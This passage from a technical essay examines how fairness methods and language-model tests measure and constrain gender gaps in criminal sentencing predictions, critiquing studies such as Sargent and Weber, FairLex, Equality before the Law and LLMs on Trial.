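Before training a model, researchers should count the men and women in every offence class, because even a large dataset may contain very few women accused of serious crimes. WCLD has 845 cases in its most serious felony class. If 20% of them involved women, there would be about 170 women in the class and about 50 in a 30% test set. A rate calculated from 50 women can be off by 14 percentage points. The actual number of women may be lower, since Starr had to exclude several offence types in which nearly everyone arrested was a man. Merging neighbouring classes gives a larger sample of women, but the merged group may mix men's more serious crimes with women's milder ones.

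The direction and spacing of charge codes need checking. In WCLD a higher number means a more serious charge, while Sargent and Weber coded the most serious class as 0 and the least serious as 5. Combining the two without reversing one of them will code some serious crimes as minor. The steps are also as uneven as those on the Kansas scale. In WCLD, the step from 10 to 11 separates a misdemeanour from a felony, while the step from 20 to 21 separates the two most serious felony classes. Here too, it is safer to enter each class as a separate category.

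The Sentencing Commission's main variable for sentence length, SENTTOT, codes a sentence of zero months as missing. Ciocanel and colleagues found 157,484 such records, 12% of the total, and changed them to zero using a related variable. Many programs drop missing values automatically. Here, that would remove people who avoided prison, and so a larger share of women than of men. Suppose imprisoned men's sentences average 55 months and imprisoned women's average 40, a gap of 15 months. If 95% of men and 81% of women go to prison, as in fiscal year 2025, counting the others as zero widens the gap to about 20 months.

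JUSTFAIR records life imprisonment as 9996 months and a death sentence as 9998. One life sentence among 1,000 men would raise their average by about 10 months, so researchers should cap these values or analyse them separately. In WCLD, the "not_detained" column is 1 for people who were released, put on probation or sentenced, so it cannot serve as a label for avoiding custody.

Finally, researchers should find out what happened to records without a clear gender. Sargent and Weber excluded defendants whose gender was unknown, and Ash and colleagues deleted records with no entry for sex. These exclusions are practical, but a study should report how many people it removed and whether their sentences differed from the rest. WCLD gives each defendant a code, so researchers can also look for people whose recorded gender changes between cases. Such a change may reflect a clerical error or a gender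 transition, and researchers cannot tell which from the file. Transgender and nonbinary defendants do not appear as separate groups in these data.

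## Applying fairness methods to sentencing decisions

The Cook County study by Sargent and Weber covers every step of a fairness test on court decisions, from the raw files to the results. They ran the test four times, once for each combination of decision (bail or charge reduction) and case type (drug or theft). They state that they were not trying to model the judicial system.

### Building a "typical judge"

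For each test, Sargent and Weber fitted the "typical" judge, their model of past decisions, to three quarters of the cases and kept the rest for testing. One version was a logistic regression, and the other used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

The label was 1 for the favourable outcome. In the bail tests, this was a "free bond", meaning release without payment. Full payment, partial payment and refusal of bail all counted as 0. In the other tests, the label was 1 if the final charge belonged to a less severe class than the initial charge.

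The models' seven inputs were the act and section of the criminal code, the class of the charge, the title of the charge at the end of the case, the defendant's age, the judge and the police agency. They did not include gender, race or criminal history. A real judge would know the defendant's record, so differences between men's and women's records may account for part of any gap the models show.

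The title of the final charge is a more serious problem, because nobody knows it until the plea bargain is over. If a case begins as drug dealing and ends as possession, the title "possession" already contains much of the answer the model is supposed to predict. Anyone repeating the test should remove that column.

### Adding a fairness constraint

To turn the "typical" judge into a "fair" one, Sargent and Weber used the exponentiated-gradient method, which comes from Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*. The method leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes what its mistakes cost. For demographic parity, the goal is to make as few errors as possible while keeping each gender's rate of positive predictions within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate:

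$$\min\ P(\hat Y\neq Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1)\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for } a=m,w$$

It works in rounds:

1. Fit an ordinary model in which every mistake costs 1.
2. Measure how far each gender's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate.
3. Add a surcharge to positive predictions for the gender whose rate is too high, and a discount for the other.
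4. Refit the model with the new costs.
5. Repeat, adjusting the surcharge each time, and average all the models.

After each round, the method updates a running score $\theta_k$ for each constraint $k$ and converts the scores into penalties $\lambda_k$:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k+\eta\,(v_k-\varepsilon),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{B\,e^{\theta_k}}{1+\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

Here $v_k$ is the current difference from the overall rate, $\eta$ sets the step size and $B$ caps the total penalty. Each gender has one constraint against a rate that is too high and another against a rate that is too low. The scores enter through an exponential, which gives the method its name, so a constraint that the model keeps violating soon dominates the others. The penalties determine each gender's surcharge. If $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women, the surcharges satisfy $p_m\delta_m+p_w\delta_w=0$,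 so a small surcharge on the larger group offsets a large discount on the smaller one.

The first invented example, with 20 men and 10 women, shows what this does. The ordinary model predicts prison for 75% of the men and 50% of the women, and makes 6 mistakes. Suppose the method now adds 0.2 to its error total for each man it predicts will go to prison, and so subtracts 0.4 for each woman. The predictions don't change yet. Of the five women with low scores, only one went to prison. Predicting prison for all five would add four mistakes and subtract 2, for a total of 2, while predicting no prison gives a total of 1.

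When the added penalty passes 0.3, the reduction passes 0.6, and predicting prison gives the lower loss for these women. The model now predicts prison for all ten women, compared with 75% of the men. The added penalty then falls again, the next model predicts prison for 50% of the women, and the cycle repeats. Averaging the models with equal weight gives a predicted prison rate of 75% for each group.

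That mixture makes 7.5 mistakes on average. Switching five randomly chosen men to "no prison" also achieved parity, but it led to 9 mistakes. Because the groups differ in size, closing the gap requires changing five predictions for men but only two or three for women. The method minimizes mistakes, so here it closes the gap by predicting prison for more women.

For equalized odds, the method measures the rates separately among people with label 1 and label 0 and sets a surcharge for each gender in both groups. For equal opportunity, it does this only among those with label 1.

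The final model picks one of the fitted models at random each time it makes a prediction. In the example, it would predict "prison" for a woman with a low score about half the time. That may be acceptable for measuring bias, but it would be hard to defend to the woman herself. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version that tries a range of surcharges and keeps one fixed model. In the example, a fixed model could achieve parity only by predicting the same outcome for everyone, because it must make the same prediction for all people with the same gender and score.

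The tolerance limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods. The standard method also handles only yes-or-no outcomes. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to labels with several categories, which would suit a choice between probation, a short prison term and a long one.

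Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones on four datasets, two of which had gender as the protected attribute. Reweighting the training cases often left substantial differences between groups. Adjusting the output of a trained model removed the differences, but it sometimes caused more errors and required knowing each person's gender when making predictions. Most of the methods reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy. However, none of the four predicted outcomes was a court's decision, and in the two gender datasets the outcomes were income and occupation.

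### The Cook County results

Sargent and Weber report these differences for charge reductions in drug cases, using logistic regression:

| Constraint | Parity difference | True positive difference | False positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("typical" judge) | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.120 |
| Demographic parity | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| Equalized odds | 0.005 | 0.068 | 0.051 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.086 |

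The demographic parity constraint almost eliminated the parity difference, but the difference in true positive rates rose from 1.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Whether the constraint made the model fairer therefore depends on the measure used.

In the last row, the true positive difference tripled under an equal opportunity constraint, which is supposed to shrink it. The difference also rose with gradient boosting, though less, from 0.018 to 0.028. Chance may be part of the reason. If a third of the defendants were women, as the study's arrest counts suggest, the test set contained about 1,400 women and 2,800 men whose charges were reduced. The difference between their true positive rates would then have a margin of error of about 3 points. That could explain a rise from 1.4 to 4.5 points, but is unlikely to explain a rise to 9.1.

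The conflict between measures in the table is an exception in the study, which made eight comparisons across both decisions, both crimes and both kinds of model. The demographic parity constraint reduced the parity difference in all eight. It also reduced the true positive difference in five, left it unchanged in one and increased it only for charge reductions in drug cases.

Sargent and Weber also "balanced" the data by randomly deleting cases with the more common outcome until both outcomes were equally frequent. In theft cases, this cut the parity difference for charge reductions from 0.121 to 0.041 before they applied any constraint. They interpret such improvements as correcting the overrepresentation of some groups, but the method balanced outcomes rather than genders or races. It also removed only about 200 of 12,862 cases, because 50.8% of these defendants had received a reduction,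 and the logistic regression already gave both outcomes equal weight. A change this small should not remove two thirds of a real difference, so the results probably depend heavily on which cases were in the sample.

### What the Cook County test leaves open

Sargent and Weber do not report how accurate any of their models are, because they wanted to focus on fairness. Without those figures, readers cannot tell whether a constraint corrected a model or made its predictions useless. Tossing a coin for every defendant would bring all three differences close to zero, and in drug cases it would be right about charge reductions half the time. Readers cannot check whether the constrained model did much better.

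The study also gives one figure per measure for race and gender together, without explaining how it combines them. The figures are absolute values, so they don't show which group the model favoured or whether a constraint reversed the direction. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 0.068 concerns gender, though the raw rates suggest that little of it does. Courts reduced charges for 48% of Black men, 49% of Black women, 51% of white men and 52% of white women, so the gap between races is about three times the gap between genders.

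The pattern is reversed for bail, where the gender gaps in free bonds favoured men and were 13 and 11 points, while the racial gaps were only 2 and 4. Sargent and Weber discuss these rates only in terms of race. Men usually fare worse in criminal courts, so a gap in their favour needs an explanation. It might come from differences in the cases, the selection of the sample or an error in the data. If the gap is real, a "fair" judge would have to be more lenient towards women than the courts were.

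Sargent and Weber also describe the label in two different ways. They first say charges were reduced "upon appeal", which would mean that a higher court had reviewed the case. Later they say they selected plea bargains, and everybody in the sample pleaded guilty. The data fit the second description. The "typical judge" in these tests is therefore closer to a typical prosecutor, since American prosecutors negotiate the charge.

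Sargent and Weber recommend equalized odds, partly because sentencing guidelines should reduce false positives, which they describe as punishing innocent people. In their data, though, a positive is a free bond or a reduced charge, so a false positive is a person for whom the model predicted leniency that the court did not grant. Equalizing the false positive rate may be worthwhile, but it does not protect innocent people from punishment.

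### One gap under two measures

Equalized odds and demographic parity have very different effects on a gap in imprisonment. Starr estimated that 86% of men and 74% of comparable women went to prison. The table uses a hypothetical court with exactly those rates, where women are 19% of defendants, as in her sample. It compares a perfect copy of that court's decisions with two models that achieve demographic parity.

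| Model | Men predicted prison | Women predicted prison | True positive difference | False positive difference | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 86% | 74% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Women raised to the men's rate | 86% | 86% | 0 | 46 points | 97.7% |
| Men lowered to the women's rate | 74% | 74% | 14 points | 0 | 90.3% |

The exact copy of the court's decisions never disagrees with the court, so it satisfies equalized odds and keeps the whole 12-point gap. Agarwal and colleagues note that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the label is related to the protected attribute. They present this as a flaw, which makes sense if the label is whether somebody repaid a loan, but the test may be meant to rule out a perfect copy when the label is a judge's decision.

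Demographic parity removes the 12-point gap whether it came from women's smaller parts in the crimes or from judges' sympathy. A researcher who wants only the most accurate model that satisfies parity will choose the second row. It changes the predictions for 12% of the women, while the third row changes them for 12% of the men, and there are fewer women than men. The second row also satisfies equal opportunity if prison is coded as 1. If "no prison" is coded as 1, it fails by 46 points, because the court spared 26 of every 100 women from prison and the model now predicts prison for 12 of those 26.

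### Fair regression for sentence length

A model that predicts a sentence in months rather than a yes-or-no outcome needs a different method. In *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) derived the predictions with the lowest possible squared error under demographic parity. Parity here means that predictions have the same distribution in each group, so the same share of men and women have predicted sentences below any given length.

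The method starts from any ordinary model. For a woman, it finds her rank among women, meaning the share of women whose predicted sentence is no longer than hers. It then finds the man with the same rank among men and averages the two predictions, weighting each by the size of that gender's group. The man gets the same result. In symbols, for a person of gender $a$ with ordinary prediction $f$,

$$g=p_m\,Q_m(r)+p_w\,Q_w(r),\qquad r=F_a(f)$$

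where $F_a$ gives the person's rank within their gender, and $Q_m(r)$ and $Q_w(r)$ are the predictions at that rank among men and women.

For the US federal courts in fiscal year 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission reports average sentences of 33 months for women and 53 for men, with women making up 12% of cases. If the ordinary model's predictions have the same averages, the fair predictions average

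$$0.12\times33+0.88\times53\approx50.6\text{ months}$$

for both genders. Women's average rises by 17.6 months and men's falls by 2.4. The total amount of predicted prison time does not change, because there are more than seven men for every woman.

The averages don't show what happens to individuals. In this invented example, each row represents a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women, and the group averages are again 53 and 33.

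| Rank within gender | Men, ordinary | Women, ordinary | Both, fair | Change for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 5 | 0 | 4.4 | +4.4 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 18.8 | +8.8 |
| Middle | 40 | 25 | 38.2 | +13.2 |
| Fourth | 70 | 45 | 67.0 | +22.0 |
| Highest fifth | 130 | 85 | 124.6 | +39.6 |

Women with the longest predicted sentences get more than three extra years, and women with no predicted custody now have some.

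Chzhen and colleagues illustrate their method with salaries, where two candidates with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same pay. The formula moves the smaller group most of the way towards the larger one, which benefits a lower-paid minority. Applied to prison sentences, it moves women most of the way towards longer terms. The weights minimize squared error and have nothing to do with whether the courts were right about the men or the women. (Whether a model should ever raise women's sentences is a separate question, which belongs with the discussion of when closing the gap is the wrong target.)

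*Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) moves one racial group's data onto the other's instead of averaging the two. Moving men's data onto women's in the same way would lower men's predictions by 20 months and leave women's unchanged. This would add about eight times as much squared error as the 50.6-month compromise.

*Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) distinguishes full demographic parity from the much weaker "demographic parity in expectation", which requires only that the means match. Adding 17.6 months to every woman's prediction and subtracting 2.4 from every man's would make the means equal, but in the table, the lowest fifth of women would then get 17.6 months and the lowest fifth of men 2.6. The distinction matters because federal sentences vary widely. About a third of the people sentenced in fiscal year 2025 received prison terms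 of up to 12 months, and about a tenth received more than 120, according to national figures from the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The Commission's averages count probation as zero and cap the longest sentences at 470 months, so a researcher who treats these cases differently will start with different means.

Ranking also has practical difficulties. Unlike the exponentiated-gradient method, it requires each person's gender at the time of prediction. It also requires a way to rank people with identical predictions. Chzhen and colleagues add a tiny random number to every prediction, which breaks ties without noticeably changing the ordinary model. In sentencing data, these random numbers can have large effects. Suppose the predictions matched the actual rates of imprisonment, so that 19% of women and 5% of men had a prediction of zero. The random numbers would determine which of these women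 rank in the lowest 5% and stay at zero. The rest, 14% of all women, would receive 88% of the sentence of a man at the same rank.

The method achieves approximate parity no matter how bad the ordinary model is. Chzhen and colleagues compare the shares of men and women whose predicted sentences fall below a given length. They prove that the largest difference between these shares at any length is, on average, at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the number of people in the smaller group used for the ranking. With all 7,861 women in the federal data, this limit is about 7 percentage points.

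### Allowing part of the gap to remain

*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves that when groups' average outcomes differ, any model with demographic parity must make large errors for at least one group. The average sentence is 33 months for women and 53 months for men, so a shared average prediction must be off by at least 10 months for one of them. A shared average of 50.6 months is 17.6 months too high for women and 2.4 months too low for men.

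One answer is to allow a limited gap between the two distributions. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the researcher choose how large that gap may be. The gap can be measured in several ways, which lead to different sentences. In the table of fifths, the gaps between men and women are 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 months.

- Limiting the *average* gap to 10 months subtracts the same amount from each gap until it reaches zero. The gaps become 0, 0, 3, 13 and 33.
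- Limiting the *largest* gap to 10 months cuts off everything above that. The gaps become 5, 10, 10, 10 and 10.
- Limiting the root mean square of the gaps shrinks them all by the same proportion. Halving the limit halves every gap.

The first option equalizes short sentences but leaves most of the difference between long ones, while the second does nearly the reverse. A study that reports only "approximate parity with a tolerance of 10 months" therefore omits an important detail by not specifying which option it used.

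A tolerance still doesn't distinguish between good and bad reasons for the gap. *Conditional demographic parity* tries to do so by requiring equal predictions only among people who match on chosen case characteristics $L$, as *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines it:

$$P(f\le t\mid A=m,L=l)=P(f\le t\mid A=w,L=l)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and } l$$

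The requirement applies only to values of $L$ that occur among both men and women. In the earlier example, 80 men in drug cases averaged 60 months and 20 women averaged 40. In fraud cases, 20 men averaged 20 months and 30 women averaged 15. Full parity would give both genders an average of 43 months. Conditional parity would give both genders an average of 56 months in drug cases and 17 in fraud cases. Men would then average 48.2 months overall and women 32.6, so a gap of 15.6 months remains, because most of the men were in drug cases.

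Quantile averaging can work the same way. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) averages the groups' distributions separately within each level of other variables, so each woman is ranked only against women with similar cases. The simpler method ranks her against all women. This is a weakness because women in the federal courts have shorter criminal records than men on average, so the woman in the middle of the women's ranking probably has a milder case than the man in the middle of the men's.

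The choice of $L$ raises the same dispute as the choice of control variables. In Kansas, Butcher and colleagues found that case characteristics could not explain roughly 30% of the gender gap in imprisonment. A model with conditional parity on those characteristics would remove roughly the unexplained 30% and keep the rest, including any favouritism prosecutors had shown women when settling the charges.

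Small groups are another obstacle. The federal sentencing grid has 258 cells, of which 215 are for people with a criminal history above the lowest category. About 2,300 women fell into those 215 cells in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 11 per cell. That is too few to estimate a distribution of sentences reliably, so researchers must merge cells, which groups less similar cases together.

### Causal methods

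Causal methods estimate what would have happened to the same person if their gender had been different. A model is *counterfactually fair* if its output would be the same in both situations. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) explains that changing only the gender entry in a person's file is not enough to test this, because gender also influences other characteristics. For example, if prosecutors charge men more harshly, a woman's file would have contained a different charge had she been a man.

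Researchers therefore diagram which variables affect which others and separate the gap into parts. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) distinguishes three effects. The direct effect is gender's influence on the decision itself, and the indirect effect passes through another variable, such as the charge. A spurious effect is a link between gender and the decision that gender did not cause. For example, if police arrested women only for unusually serious crimes, the women in the records would look more dangerous than women in general.

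*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) applies these ideas to decisions that are amounts rather than yes or no, so it could handle sentence length. Its measure of direct disparity changes gender only on the direct path to the decision and holds everything else fixed. Starr estimated that, for the women in her sample, the gap was 15.3 months among people with similar arrests and 5.7 months among people with the same final offence level. If her controls captured everything relevant, the direct effect would be 5.7 months and the remaining 9.6 would run through the offence level. A method that blocks only the direct path would leave those 9.6 months in place.

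Whether to block the other path depends on why women had lower offence levels, which the diagram cannot show. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compared two causal models, one with a direct path from gender to the decision and one without. At one decision threshold, the counterfactual gender gap was −0.150 with the direct path and +0.037 without it, so even the direction of the gap depended on the model. The paper treats the preference for one model over the other as a normative judgment.

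Causal methods also assume that no unrecorded factor influences both the characteristics in the diagram and the sentence. This assumption is hard to accept for sentencing data, because a defendant's actual role in the crime influences both the offence level and the judge's decision, and court files record that role poorly.

### Newer tests on court records

*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) tests a model that follows cases through the courts instead of predicting one decision. The data cover 2,533 criminal cases, with 19,459 hearings, from a mid-sized US city. The model uses everything recorded so far, including the clerks' notes, to predict which of 20 outcomes will occur at the next hearing. The outcomes include bail decisions, guilty pleas, and sentences with and without jail.

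When the researchers gave the model the number of outcomes to predict for each hearing, 57% of its predictions were correct, compared with 18% for guesses based on how common each outcome was. It did worse on sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34 for jail sentences and 0.38 for sentences without jail. The F1 score combines missed outcomes and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. A fairness result for those two labels would therefore apply to a model that often predicts the sentence incorrectly.

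Rosen and Culotta then changed one characteristic at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The average change was 0.32 percentage points for the number of earlier cases, 0.17 for age and 0.09 for race. They don't discuss the effect of changing gender, although it is also an input. Removing all demographic information barely affected performance, while removing the clerks' notes reduced it more than removing any other single input they tested.

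This kind of test is less informative about gender because the notes are important and can also reveal it. If a clerk writes "she", switching the gender entry leaves that word unchanged. The charges stay the same too, so the test measures at most a direct effect. Rosen and Culotta also warn that a model whose predictions change little when demographics are changed is not necessarily equally accurate for everyone. They did not report error rates by race, age or gender, and they applied no fairness constraint. They kept only cases with a single defendant, which excludes the group crimes in which women's roles matter most.

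Researchers can also use such models to look for individual cases in which the court did something unexpected. In one case, Rosen and Culotta's model predicted with 99.5% confidence that a judge would order a defendant accused of domestic abuse to stay away from the victim, but the judge issued no order. The clerk noted that the court had no information about the victim. Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing* describes a similar model for sentence length, built by a team from the American Civil Liberties Union, two universities and the Idaho Justice Project. The model estimates the usual sentence from details such as the offence and criminal history, so that the team can predict when a sentence is likely to be unusually harsh. If women usually receive shorter sentences, a researcher using such a model must decide whether to compare a woman's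 sentence with those of other women or with everyone's, because a sentence that is unusually harsh for a woman may be ordinary for defendants overall.

All of these tests use past decisions. A model can have other effects when judges consult it, because they may follow it in some cases and ignore it in others. The management researcher Yi-Jen Ho studied sentencing decisions in which judges had recommendations from AI tools. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, the recommendations helped reduce judges' leniency towards women, while racial bias persisted.

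## Testing language models on sentencing cases

Most of the models described so far use tables of codes for offences, ages and criminal records. A language model, which learns patterns of wording from large amounts of text, can use a written description of the case instead. The description may include details that the codes leave out, such as that a woman only drove the car. But pronouns, first names and words like "boyfriend" also reveal the defendant's gender, even without a gender column.

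The source of a bias is also harder to identify in a language model. A model fitted only to sentencing data can learn about gender only from that data, but a language model has usually been trained on a lot of other text first and may have picked up an association between gender and blame from novels or internet arguments.

Researchers have tested language models on sentencing cases in two main ways. Some train a model on past judgments and compare its predictions with the courts' decisions. Others give an already trained model the same case twice, changing only the defendant's gender, and compare the answers. The second method does not use recorded sentences as labels, so bias in those sentences cannot distort the comparison. However, it measures the effect of gender on the model's answers, not on the courts' decisions.

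### FairLex

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) assembled four collections of legal texts for testing fairness. One contains about 100,000 Chinese criminal cases labeled with the defendant's gender and the court's region. They re-split the cases by date, training their models on 80,000 cases from 2013 to 2017 and testing them on 12,000 from 2018. Only 8% of the training cases had female defendants.

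The model takes the facts of a case and predicts which of six bands the prison term falls in: none, up to 12 months, up to 36, up to 60, up to 120, or longer. Chalkidis and colleagues call this predicting "crime severity", but the label is the prison term the court imposed, so it also reflects any leniency the court showed.

They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six bands, which counts rare bands as much as common ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, the ordinary model scored 60.3 for men and 60.1 for women, so the small number of women in the training data did not seem to lower its score for them. Scores varied much more by region, from 56.4 in Sichuan to 66.8 in Beijing.

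Chalkidis and colleagues then tried five ways of making performance more equal. The simplest puts equal numbers of men and women in each training batch, and the other four also add a weighting or a penalty. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the larger errors. V-REx penalises differences between the groups' errors, and IRM penalises a model whose best final step would differ between groups. Adversarial removal trains a second network to predict the defendant's gender from the model's internal representation of the text, and penalises the model when the prediction is correct.

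| Training method | Average score for men and women | Score of the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Equal numbers in each batch | 59.4 | 59.1 |
| Group DRO | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| V-REx | 58.5 | 58.3 |
| IRM | 56.4 | 55.7 |
| Adversarial removal | 53.3 | 52.1 |

None of the methods raised the average score or the score of the worse-off gender. There was almost no gap between genders, so this result alone is a weak test of the methods. But they also failed to raise the score of the worst-off region, even though there was a real gap between regions.

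The model scores almost equally well for men and women, but it may still predict different sentences for them. As with equalized odds, a model that copied every court decision, leniency included, would score perfectly for both. Chalkidis and colleagues deliberately defined fairness as equal performance, so their benchmark does not measure the sentencing gap.

The bands also put terms as different as 40 and 58 months in the same category. The score doesn't reflect the direction of a mistake, so a model that often placed men one band too high and women one band too low could still score equally well for both.

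### One model for men and one for women

The gender and region markings in FairLex come from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Equality before the Law*, who used them to look for differences in the sentences themselves. Ideally, they argue, judges from different groups of courts would all decide the same cases independently. Since that is unrealistic, they trained models to stand in for the judges:

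1. Take equal numbers of men's and women's cases for one type of crime, and set aside 20% of each for testing.
2. Train one model on the men's cases and another on the women's, each predicting the prison term from the facts.
3. Give both models all the test cases.
4. Measure how far apart their predictions are, and average over the cases.

With two models, their measure for a case $c$ simplifies to

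$$S_c=\frac{|f_m(c)-f_w(c)|}{2\sigma}$$

where $f_m$ and $f_w$ are the terms predicted by the men's and women's models, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the real terms in the test group. If $\sigma$ were 10 months, a score of 0.22 would mean that the two predictions differed by 4.4 months on average.

Across nine crimes, the gender scores ranged from 0.163 for intentional injury to 0.353 for disrupting public service. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each of seven regions, and the regional scores ranged from 0.274 to 0.870. They conclude that gender matters much less than region and that gender bias in sentencing is rare, or at least rarer than regional differences.

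The scores do not support so firm a conclusion, because two models can disagree even if the courts treated everyone alike. Wang and colleagues measured this in a simulation in which every group had the same cases and the same sentences:

| Crime | Two groups, identical sentences | Men and women, real sentences | Seven groups, identical sentences | Seven regions, real sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
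| Theft | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.325 | 0.376 |
| Intentional injury | 0.153 | 0.163 | 0.228 | 0.274 |

For these two crimes, nearly all of the gender score could be noise from training the models. The regional scores are higher partly because seven models produce more noise than two.

The simulation also shows that the measure can miss a large gap. Wang and colleagues scaled one group's theft sentences to about 90% of the original and the other's to about 110%, which made the second group's terms 22% longer than the first's. The score rose only from 0.200 to 0.214, less than the typical variation between runs. The measure could therefore miss a gender gap of 13%, the size Pina-Sánchez and Brunton-Smith found in their meta-analysis.

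For some other crimes, the gender difference may be more than noise. Wang and colleagues randomly divided cases from one region into seven groups and got scores of 0.127 for traffic offences and 0.145 for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a public-order crime. The gender scores for these crimes were higher, at 0.251 and 0.351. The comparison is rough because the men's and women's cases were not limited to one region. A better check would divide the men's cases at random into two groups and train a model on each.

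Even a clear difference between the models would not show that courts treat men and women differently. If the men's model was trained on thefts by organised groups and the women's on shoplifting, the two could disagree about an unusual case because only one was trained on similar cases. The score also has no direction, so it cannot show which gender received longer sentences.

Close agreement between the two models would not rule out leniency toward women in the courts either. If officials describe a woman's part in a crime more mildly than a man's, both models will predict a shorter term from the milder description, so comparing their predictions will not reveal the leniency.

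Wang and colleagues also report that disagreement was generally greater for less serious crimes. (Chalkidis and colleagues mistakenly describe the gap as larger for more serious crimes.) The formula may explain part of the pattern. Sentences for minor crimes vary little, so $\sigma$ is small and the same difference in months produces a higher score.

They tested two ways of reducing the disagreement, but only between regions. The method that worked better for their main model began by training the text-processing part on data from all regions together. For theft, this lowered the score from 0.376 to 0.056 and the average error from 6.7 months to 5.2. Seven identically sentenced groups had produced a score of 0.325, so much of the drop to 0.056 must come from removing noise between the models rather than bias in the courts.

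### Changing only the defendant's gender

With a *paired prompt*, researchers give the same language model two versions of a case that differ only in the defendant's gender. This is close to the experiment that Gaebler and colleagues could only imagine for prosecutors. Researchers can run it thousands of times on a language model.

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 language models on 1,100 Chinese judgments. The models were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them all. The researchers varied 65 characteristics of the case and the people involved, one at a time, producing 177,100 versions. They prompted each model to act as a judge who knew Chinese law, assume that there were no unmentioned mitigating facts, and give the sentence in months. For gender, they changed a sentence stating that the defendant was male, female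 or non-binary. Court datasets like those described earlier do not allow this gender comparison.

To measure the effect, they fitted this regression for each model:

$$\ln(\text{months}+1)=\alpha\cdot\text{female}+\text{case effect}+\text{error}$$

They also included a similar term for non-binary defendants. The case effect absorbs everything that the versions of a judgment share, so $\alpha$ is estimated from differences between versions of the same case. The table shows $\alpha$ converted to percentages for nine models with a statistically significant effect.

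| Model | Women's terms compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 11% longer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% longer |
| Mistral Nemo | 8% longer |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 7% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | 6% longer |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 4% longer |
| GLM 4 | 3% shorter |
| Phi 4 | 3% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4% shorter |

Hu and colleagues used a 10% significance threshold, which would produce one or two false positives among the 15 models in their main analysis, so chance is unlikely to explain all nine gender effects. They write that models affected by gender generally treat women more leniently, but their detailed results show longer terms for women in six of these nine models. The table would match the text if its genders were reversed. Rerunning the test could show which direction is correct.

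The design may also have affected the direction of the result. The added sentence sometimes contradicted the rest of the file, and Hu and colleagues told the models to follow the added sentence when it did. If most of the original defendants were men, these contradictions would mainly appear in the female versions. The models might then have responded to the contradictions rather than to the defendant's gender.

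These models also matched judges' decisions poorly, with sentences that differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. A gender effect of a few percent in such a model is weak evidence of how a more accurate one would behave, especially since Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models tended to show more biases.

Randomness also complicates these tests. Language models have a "temperature" setting that controls how much their answers vary. When Hu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the number of characteristics with a significant effect on Phi 4's sentences fell from 39 to 12. Random variation makes a bias harder to detect, so this drop does not necessarily mean the model became fairer. Researchers should therefore run each version of a case several times and also compare repeated answers to the same version to see how often the sentence changes when the gender stays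 the same.

### GAMA-Bench and other tests of blame

Newer models have shown a more consistent pattern in private disputes. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 matched conflict scenarios, and tested 10 models on it, including some released in 2026. In each scenario, a narrator who has behaved badly begins with "I am a man" or "I am a woman" and asks for advice. One narrator, for example, runs a small beekeeping project with a partner and has diverted the money for the bees' winter sugar. The scenarios are personal and social disputes, and no model had to apply a law or choose a punishment.

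Another language model then rated the answers. Si and colleagues checked its ratings against a second rating model and against three people who compared 200 pairs of answers, and both checks broadly agreed with it. This table shows how much higher the ratings were for male narrators, averaged over the 10 models:

| Rating of the answer | Intimate relationships | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
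| Share placing full blame on the narrator | 23 points | 6 points |
| Number of punitive words | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The models were harsher on men in both the relationship scenarios and the public conflicts. In the relationship scenarios, male narrators always had a girlfriend or wife and female narrators a boyfriend or husband, so changing the narrator's gender also changed the gender of the person harmed. In the public conflicts, only the narrator's gender changed, and the severity ratings were almost equal, although male narrators still received more blame.

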